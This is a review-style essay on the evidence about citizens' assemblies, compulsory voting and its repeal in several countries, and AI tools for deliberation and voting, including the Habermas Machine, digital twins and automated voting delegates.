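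Respondents on the losing side of a decision rated the process 0.7 points fairer on a scale from 0 to 10 when it included an assembly, and they were about 0.4 points more willing to accept the decision. The gains came mainly from people who distrusted politicians. A referendum had a larger effect than an assembly, raising perceived fairness by about 1.5 points and acceptance by 1.1. That makes sense if people care about having a say themselves, since everyone can vote in a referendum but very few people are chosen for an assembly.

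Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022), in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, ran a similar test with 3,102 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. They wrote fake newspaper articles about how the regional government had decided to spend €10 million on transport. In some versions, 50 randomly chosen citizens had recommended two measures, and the government adopted both, one or neither.

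| Change compared with having no assembly | Irish experiment (scale 0–10) | Flemish experiment (scale 1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Advice followed: fairness | +0.96 | +0.64 |
| Advice followed: acceptance | +0.58 | +0.45 |
| Advice ignored: fairness | +0.45 | −0.64 |
| Advice ignored: acceptance | +0.14 (may be chance) | −0.53 |

The two experiments agree that following the advice helps. They disagree about ignoring it, which did no measurable harm in Ireland but left the Flemish government worse off than if it had never asked. The difference may come from the design of the Irish study. Every respondent lost, so an assembly whose advice parliament overturned must have been on the respondent's side. People may have given the process some credit because a group of ordinary citizens had agreed with them. In the Flemish experiment a computer drew the recommended and adopted measures at random, which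 avoids this problem, so its result is the better guide to what happens when a government ignores advice. (Its sample had too many older, educated men, however, and about a third of the respondents did not properly take in the articles.)

Adopting one measure out of two was also worse than having no assembly, by 0.15 to 0.32 points depending on the question. This should worry governments more than the result for ignoring the advice completely, because partial adoption is more common. Van Dijk and Lefevere cite an OECD survey of 55 assemblies and similar bodies. Some of the recommendations were put into practice in about half the cases, all of them in four in ten, and none in one in ten.

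Paulis and colleagues surveyed 1,777 people in Luxembourg two months after the country's climate assembly reported, and asked about five of its more demanding proposals, including higher carbon taxes. Liking a proposal was the strongest predictor of accepting it. Among people who disliked a proposal, those who considered assemblies a fair way to make decisions were more willing to see it go ahead. This is only a correlation, and easy-going people may be more likely both to approve of assemblies and to put up with policies they dislike.

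It is also unclear which feature of an assembly people respond to. In *Public trust in advisory mini-publics*, Himmelroos, Jäske and Setälä (2025) gave 2,992 Finns varying descriptions of a real citizens' jury on climate policy. Trust in the jury rose when people read its recommendations and the reasons for them. Overall trust did not rise when they learned that university researchers had organised it, that its members came from a random sample or that they had questioned experts. Sortition is supposed to give these bodies their authority, so the result is awkward for their advocates. Perhaps people mostly respond to a good argument, and the same argument might work as well from a source that costs less. The experiment did not test this, because nobody read the same recommendations attributed to a ministry.

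Other recent evidence is also discouraging. Suiter, Saude and McNally (2025), in *Climate change assemblies as spaces for the potential mitigation of climate policy*, tested whether showing people in five European countries an account of an imaginary climate assembly would weaken beliefs such as the idea that climate policies harm the economy. It made little difference to most of the 5,556 respondents, although it affected some sceptics more. All these experiments also tell people about an assembly, which many would not otherwise know about. Germann and colleagues note that about two thirds of Irish voters had heard of theirs, but Suiter and colleagues cite a finding that more than 40 per cent of Germans had never heard of citizens' assemblies.

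If the participation hypothesis is right, the effects on members themselves should be larger. *The Impact of Citizens' Assemblies on Democratic Resilience* reports that in a German field experiment, 435 people who met their members of parliament in local assemblies gained trust in politics and became more politically active, compared with 2,748 others from the same districts. Meeting their representatives may have raised their trust more than deliberating did. Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues (2025) compared members of an Austrian assembly on wealth inequality with volunteers who had missed out in the draw, and found that members learned a good deal about the subject. Because both groups had volunteered, the gain can't simply reflect volunteers' greater interest. However, learning more about a subject doesn't by itself make people more likely to vote.

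### The accountability objection

People can vote against a politician whose decision they dislike, but they cannot vote out assembly members, who go home when their work ends. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that the public should not "blindly defer" to such a group, as Himmelroos and colleagues put it. A random sample may think like the public at first, but after weeks of hearing evidence, its members may have changed their minds for reasons that nobody outside has heard. A citizen who still disagrees has no obvious reason to accept their conclusion, even if the members resemble the population perfectly.

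Defenders usually reply that assemblies only advise. In Ireland, politicians chose what to put to a referendum, and voters decided the outcome and could punish the politicians afterwards. Some theorists suggest that citizens should treat assemblies as "trusted proxies", sources of information to consult when they have no time to study an issue. There is some evidence that this can work without blind deference. In a Finnish field experiment on forest policy, people who read a citizens' jury's statement learned more about the issue, according to the University of Turku's *Citizens’ Jury Statement Increased Readers’ Knowledge of the Issue*.

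This answers Lafont's objection fairly well, but it makes the assembly easy to ignore. The government that commissions it usually picks the question and the date, then adopts the recommendations it likes. If the recommendations were binding, ministers could not choose among them, but Lafont's objection would apply in full. The Flemish results suggest that people mind when a government asks for advice and then disregards it.

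Athens gave real power to people chosen by lot and held them to account without elections. Officials faced questions about their fitness before taking office. When their year ended, auditors checked their accounts, and any citizen could bring a complaint about their conduct. Jurors were the exception, and in a comedy by Aristophanes an old juror boasts that nobody can call him to account for his verdicts.

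A modern assembly could publish its evidence and reasons, and require members to declare their interests and any contact with lobbyists. Others could then demand reasons from the assembly, but they still could not remove its members. Members do not face re-election, but they also have no donors or party leader to please, so an election would have less to correct. These safeguards seem enough for an assembly that writes a report, but much too little for one with the power to raise taxes.

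The German-speaking community of Belgium has tried to make politicians answer to its citizens' assemblies. Since 2019, a permanent council of 24 citizens chosen by lot has decided what the assemblies will discuss. Parliament can reject any or all of their recommendations, but it must debate them and give public reasons for each rejection.

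## Compulsory voting and what happens when it is repealed

Belgium became the first country to make voting compulsory in 1893, according to Hennau and Ackaert's *Compulsory Voting and Voter Turnout in the Low Countries* (2022). Under pressure from the socialist movement, parliament had just given every man a vote, and some men more than one. Conservative Catholics feared that the larger electorate would be more radical, and compulsory voting was a concession to them. By 2008, 32 countries had a compulsory voting law.

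To enforce compulsory voting, a state needs a register of who should vote and a record of who did. Austria and Belgium register citizens automatically, while Australia has required its citizens to enrol since 1911. Polling staff mark off each voter's name, and the Australian Electoral Commission later writes to people whose names weren't marked. They can give a good reason, such as illness, or pay A$20. Those who ignore the letters may be taken to court and face a larger fine.

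Compulsory voting usually requires people only to turn up and cast a ballot. Belgians may hand in a blank one, according to The Brussels Times' *Voting becomes voluntary in Flanders local elections*. Because the ballot is secret, officials can see a voter put a paper in the box but not whether it is blank. Australian law formally requires voters to mark the paper, but officials cannot enforce this.

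Enforcement has varied widely. In the Swiss canton of Vaud, which made voting in federal referendums compulsory from 1925 to 1948, police visited non-voters at home to collect two francs, more than an unskilled worker earned in an hour. Austria, where some states had compulsory voting until the 2000s, almost never fined anyone. It accepted almost any excuse, including work and family matters, and did not normally ask for proof.

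### Australia after 1924

In Australia's 1922 federal election, 59 per cent of registered voters turned out. Parliament made voting compulsory in 1924, and turnout at the next election was 91 per cent. It has stayed at around 90 per cent or higher since. The 32-point jump somewhat exaggerates the law's effect, because turnout in 1922 was unusually low. It had been 78 per cent in 1917 and 72 per cent in 1919.

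The Australian states offer a better test because they made voting compulsory in their own elections at different times. Queensland did so in 1915, Victoria, New South Wales and Tasmania in the later 1920s, Western Australia in 1936 and South Australia in 1942. Victoria therefore had compulsory voting for years before South Australia did. A depression or an unpopular prime minister would have affected voters in both states, so if Labor gained more in Victoria when its law changed, the law is a likely explanation.

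*Electoral and Policy Consequences of Voter Turnout* (Fowler 2013) used this staggered adoption to estimate that compulsory voting raised turnout by 24 percentage points and the Labor Party's share of votes and seats by 7 to 10 points. Before voting became compulsory, wealthy Australians voted at much higher rates than working-class ones.

These effects are very large. Suppose Labor had been winning 45 per cent of the vote at a turnout of 67 per cent. If turnout rose to 91 per cent and nobody who already voted changed sides, Labor would have to win 72 to 83 per cent of the additional voters to gain 7 to 10 points. That is possible if the law brought out mostly poor people at a time when class decided most votes. But there were only six states, and their governments chose when to change the law, so some of Labor's gain may have had other causes.

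Introducing compulsory voting does not always help the governing party. Queensland's Liberal government introduced it because it thought Labor's trade unions were better at getting supporters to the polls, but it lost to Labor at the first election held under the new law.

Fowler also estimated that compulsory voting increased spending on pensions. This estimate compares Australia as a whole with other rich countries instead of using the staggered adoption, so other changes in Australia in those decades could also explain the increase. *Compulsory voting* (2020), a briefing by the Australia Institute, a think tank that favours the law, presents the higher age pension as politicians' response to the new voters. That is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence on Labor's vote.

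### Police at the door in Vaud, unpaid fines in Austria

The law had an even larger effect on votes in Vaud. Bechtel, Hangartner and Schmid (2016), in *Does compulsory voting increase support for leftist policy?*, studied 21 federal referendums between 1908 and 1948 in which the Social Democrats and the pro-business Free Democrats recommended opposite votes. They compared Vaud's districts with districts in cantons with voluntary voting. Both groups voted on the same questions on the same days, so differences between the questions could not distort the comparison.

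Compulsory voting raised turnout in these referendums by 33 points. The estimates imply the following votes for every 100 people entitled to vote in Vaud:

| | Without compulsion | With compulsion |
|---|---|---|
| For the Social Democrats' position | 12 | 35 |
| For the Free Democrats' position | 38 | 48 |
| Did not cast a valid vote | 50 | 17 |

The left's position therefore won about 70 per cent of the additional votes, and its share of all votes rose by 19 points, to 42 per cent. The precise figure is uncertain because only one canton changed its law. Bechtel and colleagues found a similar pattern across all the Swiss cantons from 1908 to 1970, but this is only a correlation.

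The Social Democrats had opposed the law because they expected it to be expensive to run and feared that the fine would infuriate their own low-income supporters. The Free Democrats, who held a majority in the cantonal parliament, passed it to give their French-speaking canton more weight in federal votes. It helped their opponents, as the Liberals' law had in Queensland.

Compulsory voting had very different effects in Austria, whose nine states introduced and repealed it at different times and for different elections. *Compulsory Voting, Turnout, and Government Spending* (Hoffman, León and Lombardi, 2015) compared the states as Fowler had, using every state and national election from 1949 to 2010. Compulsion raised turnout from about 80 to 90 per cent, even though fines were rarely imposed. It had no detectable effect on the left's share of the vote, the number of parties or the winner's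 margin.

State spending did not change detectably either. The best estimate is a rise of about 3 per cent, but the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 1 per cent to a rise of 7 per cent. For comparison, other economists estimate that giving American women the vote raised health spending by about a third. One limitation is that the Austrian states had little freedom to enlarge their budgets, because the federal government collects over 95 per cent of taxes. They could move money between welfare, roads and administration, but Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that they did.

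### Why more equal turnout need not change policy

New voters change elections only if they want something different from the old ones and vote accordingly. The intuitive expectation that governments will do more for poor people who start voting depends on this, as does Barack Obama's 2015 prediction that universal voting would "completely change the political map" of the United States.

Even if compulsory voting brings out people who lean left, the result may not change. If 80 of every 100 citizens vote and the right wins 52 per cent, adding ten voters who favour the left by 55 to 45 lowers the right's share only to 51.2 per cent, so it still wins. In Vaud the additional voters made up 40 per cent of everyone who voted, a far larger share than in this example, and they leaned much further to one side.

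Hoffman and colleagues think Austria's additional voters hardly leaned toward any party. In surveys, compulsion seemed to raise turnout most among people who had little interest in politics, supported no party and didn't regularly read newspapers. It also seemed to bring out more people on low incomes, but if they had no strong views about policy, their votes would have been spread across the parties. A party has little reason to court people who won't notice what it does for them. The survey results are only suggestive, because the samples were much smaller than the election data.

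The kind of vote matters too. In referendums, Swiss voters decided directly on matters such as a public pension, and the Social Democrats told their supporters how to vote, whereas Austrian voters had to choose between parties with positions on dozens of issues. Heavy fines may also bring out a different group from light ones, since a two-franc fine hurts a labourer more than a lawyer. Compulsory voting probably moves policy to the left when turnout would otherwise be low, the missing voters are mostly poor and politics is about class. It may not have a similar effect in a rich country today where four fifths of people already vote.

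### Knowledge, habit and resentment

Defenders of compulsory voting often hope it will get people to pay attention to politics, but the evidence is mixed. Hoffman and colleagues cite a study by Victoria Shineman, which found that compulsory voting made Austrians better informed. They also cite De León and Rizzi's study of students in Brazil, where voting is optional at 16 and 17 and compulsory from 18. The students voted more once they had to, but knew no more about politics.

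If the participation hypothesis were right, people would also keep voting after the law had gone. Vaud is a good place to look for such a habit, because people there had voted under threat of a fine for most of two decades. As Bechtel, Hangartner and Schmid report in *Compulsory Voting, Habit Formation, and Political Participation*, average turnout in federal referendums was:

| Period | Vaud | Cantons with voluntary voting |
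|---|---|---|
| 1900–1924, voluntary | 46% | 47% |
| 1925–1948, compulsory in Vaud | 84% | 54% |
| After 1948, voluntary | 35% | 43% |

When Vaud repealed compulsory voting and its fine for not voting, turnout fell immediately to about the level expected if the law had never existed. While the law was in force, people also voted somewhat more in cantonal referendums and federal elections, but mostly when these fell on the same day as a compulsory vote. They did not sign more petitions.

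Compulsion may also make some people angrier. The political scientist Shane Singh, who has studied compulsory voting across many countries, found that people who already think badly of democracy are more dissatisfied with it where they have to vote, especially if the state enforces the duty. Countries that punish non-voters may differ from others in ways that also cause resentment, so the cause is uncertain. If compulsion is responsible, that would weaken the argument that it increases perceived legitimacy, because the law would raise turnout while deepening the hostility of those least willing to accept the outcome.

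Evidence from blank and spoiled ballots supports the same conclusion. In Austria, invalid ballots rose by 1.5 to 3 for every ten additional voters. In Chile's compulsory election for a constitutional council in May 2023, more than a fifth of ballots were blank or invalid. Some of these voters were protesting, and others were probably confused or had no preference.

### Repeal in the Netherlands, Chile and Flanders

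A government can switch to voluntary voting at any time, without new technology. Vaud did so in 1948, mainly because enforcement was expensive. The fines were two francs each and raised only 8,000 to 16,000 francs per referendum, so 4,000 to 8,000 people paid.

| Change | Turnout before | Turnout after | Latest comparable vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands repeals, 1970 (local elections) | 91% (1966) | 67% (1970) | 51% (2022) |
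| Chile repeals, 2012 (presidential, share of adults) | 59% (2009) | 49% (2013) | n/a |
| Chile restores, 2022 (national votes) | 56% (2021) | 86% (2022) | 85% (2025) |
| Flanders repeals, in force 2024 (local elections) | 93% (2018) | 64% (2024) | n/a |

The Dutch introduced compulsory voting in 1917, together with proportional representation and the vote for all men. Catholic politicians wanted it because they feared that some of their supporters would stay at home. In 1970 the main argument for repeal was that the state should treat citizens as "political adults". Hennau and Ackaert describe the decision as hardly controversial, although research already suggested that turnout would fall, and by more in some social groups than in others. Turnout recovered better in national elections than in local ones. About 79 per cent of eligible voters took part in the parliamentary election of 2021,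 compared with half in the local elections a year later.

Before 2012, voter registration in Chile was voluntary, but anyone who registered had to vote for life. Many young people never signed up. In 2009 about 88 per cent of registered voters cast a ballot, but those who voted made up only 59 per cent of adults. Politicians from both main coalitions supported a reform that registered everyone automatically and made voting voluntary. They hoped to bring in younger voters, but turnout fell, to 35 per cent in the local elections of 2016.

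Congress then made voting compulsory for the 2022 referendum on a new constitution, and 86 per cent of the electorate took part. Members from the left and the right voted to restore compulsory voting permanently, and the change took effect in early 2023. About 85 per cent voted in the 2025 presidential election.

Chile's new voters showed no sign of favouring the left. In 2020, with 51 per cent turnout, 78 per cent of voters supported writing a new constitution. In 2022, with compulsory voting, 62 per cent rejected the left-leaning draft. The difference between the two results doesn't measure the effect of compulsion, because the questions were different and many people who had wanted a new constitution disliked the draft. In 2025 a clear majority elected the conservative José Antonio Kast president.

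The most recent repeal was in Flanders, for local elections. The Belgian constitution makes voting compulsory in national elections, but the regions have set the rules for local ones since 2002. Hennau said in an interview with UHasselt that the liberal party Open VLD and, less insistently, the nationalist N-VA had pressed for years to end compulsory voting. Bart Somers, a liberal minister, proposed the repeal, and liberals, nationalists, Christian democrats and the far right passed it in July 2021. Somers argued that parties would now have to explain why voting mattered. More than twenty political scientists had warned in a newspaper that turnout would fall and become less equal.

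Turnout in the Flemish local elections of 13 October 2024 was 63.5 per cent, 29 points lower than in 2018. *Youth participation in representative democracy*, a page by the European Union agency EACEA, puts turnout at 93.5 per cent in that June's Flemish regional election, when voting was still compulsory. Habit again kept fewer people voting than expected. In a poll that June, 85 per cent had said they would probably vote in October. Local voting remained compulsory in Wallonia, where turnout was 85 per cent, and in Brussels, where it was 80 per cent, so many people ignore a duty that the authorities rarely enforce.

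*Evaluatierapport afschaffing van de opkomstplicht* (Coudron, Craeghs and colleagues, 2025), the government's official evaluation, used a survey of about 1,400 Flemings. Turnout was 86 per cent among people over 65 and 56 per cent among those aged 18 to 24. It was 14 points higher among people with a higher-education qualification than among those without one, and 27 points higher among people of Belgian origin than among people of foreign origin. Turnout differed most by interest in local politics, with a gap of 44 points.

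Hooghe and Stiers (2025), in *Abolishing Compulsory Voting*, surveyed the same Flemish voters before and after the repeal. They found that it particularly reduced voting among women and people with little interest in politics but, in contrast to the earlier finding, had no significant effect linked to education. They also found no substantial change in the average policy views of those who voted, which fits the Austrian results.

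It is hard to say which study is right about education. Coudron and colleagues measured who voted after the repeal, whereas Hooghe and Stiers could follow changes in the same people. But the official survey reached too few people with only primary schooling, and 74 per cent of its respondents had voted, 10 points above turnout in the population. A survey that misses the least educated non-voters will tend to understate the education gap in turnout.

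Flemish municipalities put up posters and ran information campaigns, but these had no measurable effect on turnout once researchers accounted for the local population. Belga News Agency's *Elections 2024* (2024) reported that after the election the left called the result damaging to democracy, while the right said that politicians should motivate people instead of obliging them. The Brussels Times' *Without mandatory voting, young, less educated voters tend to stay away* reported that a committee of the Flemish Parliament was due to use the evaluation to discuss the future of compulsory voting.

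### Liberty and the collective-action problem

The main objection to compulsory voting is that a right to vote includes a right not to. People may abstain because they find every candidate unacceptable, because their religion forbids taking part in politics, or because they know too little to choose. The usual answer is that a blank ballot accommodates all these reasons, since the state then requires only a short trip to the polls. That answers much of the objection, but people who want nothing to do with an election must still take part or pay a fine. Accepting blank ballots also means the law can't guarantee that the people it brings to the polls will express a preference.

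Defenders reply that voluntary voting leaves people with a collective-action problem, in which each person does what is individually sensible and everyone ends up worse off. Suppose a million poor tenants would each gain $200 from a housing law. Each additional tenant who votes makes the law one millionth more likely to pass, and voting takes $10 worth of time. A tenant who thinks only of personal gain stays at home, because the vote is worth a fiftieth of a cent to that tenant, even though it is worth $200 to the tenants as a group. If they all voted, each would lose $10 worth of time and gain $200.

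Compulsion solves this by assuring each tenant that the others will vote too. It also gives politicians a reason to listen to them. The Australian political theorist Lisa Hill, quoted by Bechtel and colleagues, fears that without compulsion, those who abstain may enter "a self-fulfilling cycle of quiescence, alienation and government neglect". On this view, the duty to vote resembles a tax, which also restricts people's freedom to provide something they could not easily get by acting separately.

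The comparison with a tax fails if the additional votes cancel out. A million landlords might each lose $200 from the same law. If compulsion brings out the law's supporters and opponents equally, everyone spends $10 and the result stays the same. For this reason, some economic theorists have argued that compulsory voting makes people worse off on balance, although others have concluded the opposite. The collective-action argument is strongest where turnout is very unequal, as it was in Australia and Vaud in the 1920s. It is much weaker where the missing voters want roughly what everyone else wants, as seems to have been the case in Austria.

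Flemish non-voters' reasons support each side to some extent. More than 40 per cent said that illness, work, a holiday or another personal circumstance had stopped them, and a quarter said politics didn't interest them. When Coudron and colleagues asked non-voters a few months later what they would do if they could choose again, 32 per cent said they would vote, so the old duty might have been a useful push for them. Half said they would stay at home again. Of everyone surveyed, 46 per cent thought local voting should be compulsory and 34 per cent thought it should not.

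## AI mediators, simulated citizens and automated voting delegates

Many people stay away from elections and citizens' assemblies, some because they are busy. AI could reduce the time it takes to participate in three ways, each leaving people less to do than the one before. An AI mediator helps people find common ground while they discuss an issue themselves. A simulated respondent is a model that predicts what a person would say, so nobody has to ask them. A voting delegate casts a person's vote for them.

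### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the best-known AI mediator. They named it the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in Britain, mostly in groups of about five. Group members never talk to each other. They write to the machine in private, and a round on one question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, takes about 15 minutes:

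1. Each person writes a short opinion, 65 words long on average.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements based on these opinions.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The software combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes in an election, and shows the group the drafts that do best.
5. People rank these drafts themselves, then criticise the winner in writing.
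6. The machine writes new drafts that take account of the criticism, holds another simulated election and asks the group to rank the results.

The voting rule, the Schulze method, picks any draft that would beat every other draft head to head. Suppose two of five people most like a draft in favour of letting 16-year-olds vote, two most like a draft against it, and one prefers a compromise that the other four rank second. The compromise wins because it beats each of the other drafts by three to two, even though only one person ranks it first.

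Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups. One member of each group, who had some training but was not a professional, acted as mediator and was offered a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants chose the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time, a modest lead.

Discussion through the machine also left groups less divided. In one of the three main samples, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 23 to 39 per cent. People who only read and rated each other's opinions did not converge. But opinions converged about as much in rounds where the human mediator had written the better statement, so the benefit may come from having any mediator. The machine's main advantages would then be its speed, since it writes a statement in seconds, and its very low cost.

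The minority made up 29 per cent of the average divided group, and the machine's first statements gave its views the same weight. After the critiques, that weight rose to 36 per cent. People's own opinions nevertheless moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to match the British population, in three weekly one-hour sessions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit did not change. Unlike an ordinary citizens' assembly, this one heard no expert evidence. The machine can't check facts either, so if a group is misinformed, it may write a clear statement that repeats the group's mistakes.

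### Mediators since 2024

Later experiments give more reason for caution. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three discussed by live chat how to divide real donations among charities. In the larger of the paper's two experiments, each of 225 groups held three five-minute discussions, one without AI and two with an AI facilitator. The facilitator did not significantly increase agreement, though most groups agreed so closely anyway that there was little room for improvement.

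Participants still preferred having the facilitator, often because they felt that it included everyone, but speaking turns in the transcripts were just as unequal as before. The facilitators also changed how the budget was divided. One charity, the Global Fund for Women, received 5.5 percentage points less of the budget with one style of facilitator and 3.8 points less with the other. The chat logs suggest that this happened because an unusual proposal gains weight when the facilitator repeats it in a neat summary.

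Parisi and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and they had no human facilitators for comparison. A human chair who summarizes badly could bias a meeting just as much, but a widely used model could bias thousands of meetings in the same direction.

People who have not tried AI facilitation tend to dislike the idea. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, described tasks such as summarising arguments and checking facts to 1,850 Germans, randomly varying whether a human or an AI did them. Respondents were less willing to join a discussion when an AI did the work, and expected the discussion to be worse. Those who saw AI as risky were especially reluctant. If such people stay away from AI-run assemblies, organisers may need to add a quota for attitudes to AI.

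Public bodies have mostly used AI to support discussions among people. Sorota's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* describes how organisers of an assembly on youth homelessness in Deschutes County, Oregon, used it to record and analyse members' discussions. With the members' consent, outsiders can hear highlights of meetings that are usually closed. In Taiwan, the vTaiwan platform sorts thousands of public comments to show where people agree, while citizens and officials remain responsible for the proposals.

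Reber (2025) complains in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* that most AI-based civic platforms offer better surveys rather than deliberation. This criticism applies only partly to the Habermas Machine, because people respond to a statement that contains other people's views and often change their minds. The machine is more vulnerable to Volpe's objection, cited in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), that a system built to maximise consensus may work against deliberation. A group sometimes needs to find out exactly why it disagrees, and a statement that everyone can endorse may hide the reason.

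### Predicting what people would say

The simplest way to simulate a citizen is to give a language model a short description, such as "a 68-year-old retired teacher in Leeds", and ask it to answer as that person. A digital twin uses much more information about one real individual. Researchers give the model the person's answers to earlier surveys or the transcript of a long interview, or train it further on such data, and then ask it new questions.

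The results look impressive on one measure and poor on another. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reviews digital twins of 2,058 Americans who had answered hundreds of questions about their personality, reasoning and economic choices. The twins were about 72 per cent accurate, or 88 per cent after adjusting for how consistently people repeat their own answers. In another project, twins based on interviews scored 83 per cent on this adjusted measure, compared with 74 per cent for models given only people's demographic details.

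A model can predict people's answers accurately without distinguishing between them. If 80 of 100 residents want a new library, a model that answers "yes" for all of them is right 80 per cent of the time but identifies none of the opponents. A stricter test is whether people who give higher answers also have digital twins that give higher answers. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that across 19 studies this correlation was only about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, so the twins accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation between people. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compares the correlation to that between height and intelligence, but also finds that detailed twins do better than simple personas.

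Models match averages better than they match individuals, and their accuracy for groups is somewhere in between. In a comparison with 67,201 people in 74 countries, which *Answering the persona, not the person* also reviews, models reproduced most of the differences between demographic groups but only about half of the cultural dimensions. In a large European survey, how well a model matched averages was unrelated to how well it matched individuals, so a simulation may get the national result right and still be wrong about most of the people in it.

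Simulated people's answers also vary less than real people's, and on any given topic they may all lean the same way. The direction of the lean changes unpredictably from topic to topic, so a correction that works for questions about tax may make answers about immigration worse.

This is a serious problem for a simulated citizens' assembly. A hundred twins might produce the right average opinion on a new bus timetable but leave out the one night-shift nurse who would have pointed out that the last bus leaves before her shift ends. An opinion poll can still be accurate without one unusual answer, but in a discussion that answer may change everyone else's. Simulation is safer as a rehearsal, for example to find confusing questions before a real assembly meets.

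### Delegates that vote

In a 2018 talk, the physicist César Hidalgo proposed giving every citizen a software agent that would learn their views and vote on laws for them. Citizens would decide what information to give the agent and could check how it voted. A parliament could then have as many members as the country has citizens.

Hidalgo later tested part of this idea with Jairo Gudiño and Umberto Grandi, in a 2024 paper on language models as agents for "augmented democracy". They asked Brazilians to choose between policies from the programmes of the two main candidates in the 2022 presidential election, and trained models to predict choices that the models had not seen. The models' predictions were more accurate than assuming that people support everything their preferred candidate proposes. The first version of the paper reported accuracy of 69 to 76 per cent, and higher accuracy for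 liberal and university-educated participants. That bias matters because these people are already more likely than others to take part in politics.

Whether automated delegates produce the right result depends on which votes they get wrong as well as how many. Suppose 55 of 100 citizens support a proposal and 45 oppose it, and 18 of their delegates vote the wrong way. The proposal still passes 55 to 45 if the errors are split evenly between the two sides, but it fails 63 to 37 if all 18 delegates represent supporters.

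| | Errors spread evenly | Errors mostly among supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters whose delegate votes against | 10 | 14 |
| Opponents whose delegate votes in favour | 8 | 4 |
| Votes in favour | 53 | 45 |
| Result | Passes | Fails |

The delegates are 82 per cent accurate in both cases, but in one they reverse the majority's decision. Even well-trained delegates could make uneven errors like these if the underlying model leans one way on the topic.

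Delegates could represent people who now have no say. If reading about a local decision and voting on it takes half an hour, fifty decisions a year take 25 hours. A parent with two jobs may not have that time but might manage one 45-minute interview. A delegate that is right three times out of four could serve that parent better than no representation, provided that its mistakes do not all favour the same side. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) also mentions a more modest use of AI, in which it helps people pass their vote to somebody with similar views, so that a human still makes the decision.

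*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) presents a public website where AI agents take part in discussions on their users' behalf. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. It periodically checks the open discussions, joins those it judges it has enough information about, writes an opinion in the user's name and ranks possible group statements. The site combines the rankings using the same method as the Habermas Machine, and the results do not bind any government. Users can correct anything their agent has done, and a weekly email shows them the action most likely to have misrepresented them.

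Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone were more alike than opinions based on an interview about the topic. Their average similarity was 0.745, compared with 0.649 for the interview-based opinions, on a scale where 1 means identical. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive. The comparison includes only 33 opinions from topic interviews, and people who complete an interview may already have more unusual views. But the pattern matches the lack of variety among digital twins.

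Of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion, only eight revised one. Perhaps the others were satisfied, but it seems more likely that most never looked, in which case they participated only in name. A correction changes only what the agent does in future, so a user whose agent has misread them in thirty discussions must find and fix all thirty. Low and colleagues warn that such agents could distort group decisions while making participation look broad.

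### Accepting a decision that goes the other way

Political scientists call the losing side's willingness to accept a decision as legitimate "losers' consent". In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could strengthen it in an experiment with 181 Americans. About half first spent 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer about their lives and their views on work. Everyone later voted on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to reduce inequality, and a strong preference for domestic over foreign applicants.

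Before seeing the result, about half of the participants explored a chart that arranged earlier interviewees by how much an AI model predicted they would support the proposal. They had to open three profiles, from people with low, medium and high predicted support, and could listen to recordings of those people describing their experiences. The other half saw only the result. All participants saw a result that went against their own vote.

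| Effect of seeing the chart | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Understanding how the group reached the decision | +0.77 |
| Trust in the process | +0.71 |
| Willingness to comply | +0.34 (may be chance) |
| Feeling heard | +0.29 (may be chance) |
| Support for the policy itself | +0.10 (may be chance) |

The large increase in trust occurred without people changing their minds about the policies. But the comparison group received almost no explanation, so a plain page of vote totals and arguments might also have raised trust. Nobody had to obey anything, and the evidence on willingness to comply is weaker than the evidence on trust. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the AI predictions from the effect of hearing real people speak. In follow-up interviews, several participants said the voices made the others seem like real people.

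The AI interview made people feel more heard, by about half a standard deviation. But among those who had done the interview, the chart's effect on trust fell from 0.71 to about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants had put more into the process and so reacted worse when they lost. If so, asking people for more input could make defeat harder to accept.

The most troubling feature of the experiment, though its design required it, is that the researchers fixed the results in advance and chose which profiles to show so that average support matched the false outcome. Whether participants supported or opposed the $30 wage, they saw a crowd that leaned the other way. Participants who saw this chart trusted the process more than those who saw nothing. A government could use the same tool to explain an honest vote or to make a dishonest one convincing, and nobody could tell which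 it had done from higher perceived legitimacy alone.

The model's predictions matched the interviewees' stated positions 82 per cent of the time. This was a fairly easy test, because the interviewer had already asked about the three topics it covered. A delegate would often have to vote on matters that its user had never mentioned.

### If the predictions were perfect

Better models may fix many of these faults. If a model could predict every citizen's vote without error, an election would provide no new information about how people wanted to vote, and the forecast would also cover those who would have stayed at home. If the only purpose of voting were to measure opinion, there would be little reason to keep holding elections.

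People also give consent when they vote, and a forecast of their votes can't replace that consent. A surgeon who is certain that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask, because the decision belongs to the patient. Doctors act on their best guess when a patient is unconscious, but most citizens can be asked. Sorota similarly argues that "a decision explained is still a decision imposed," even when an AI system explains its reasoning well.

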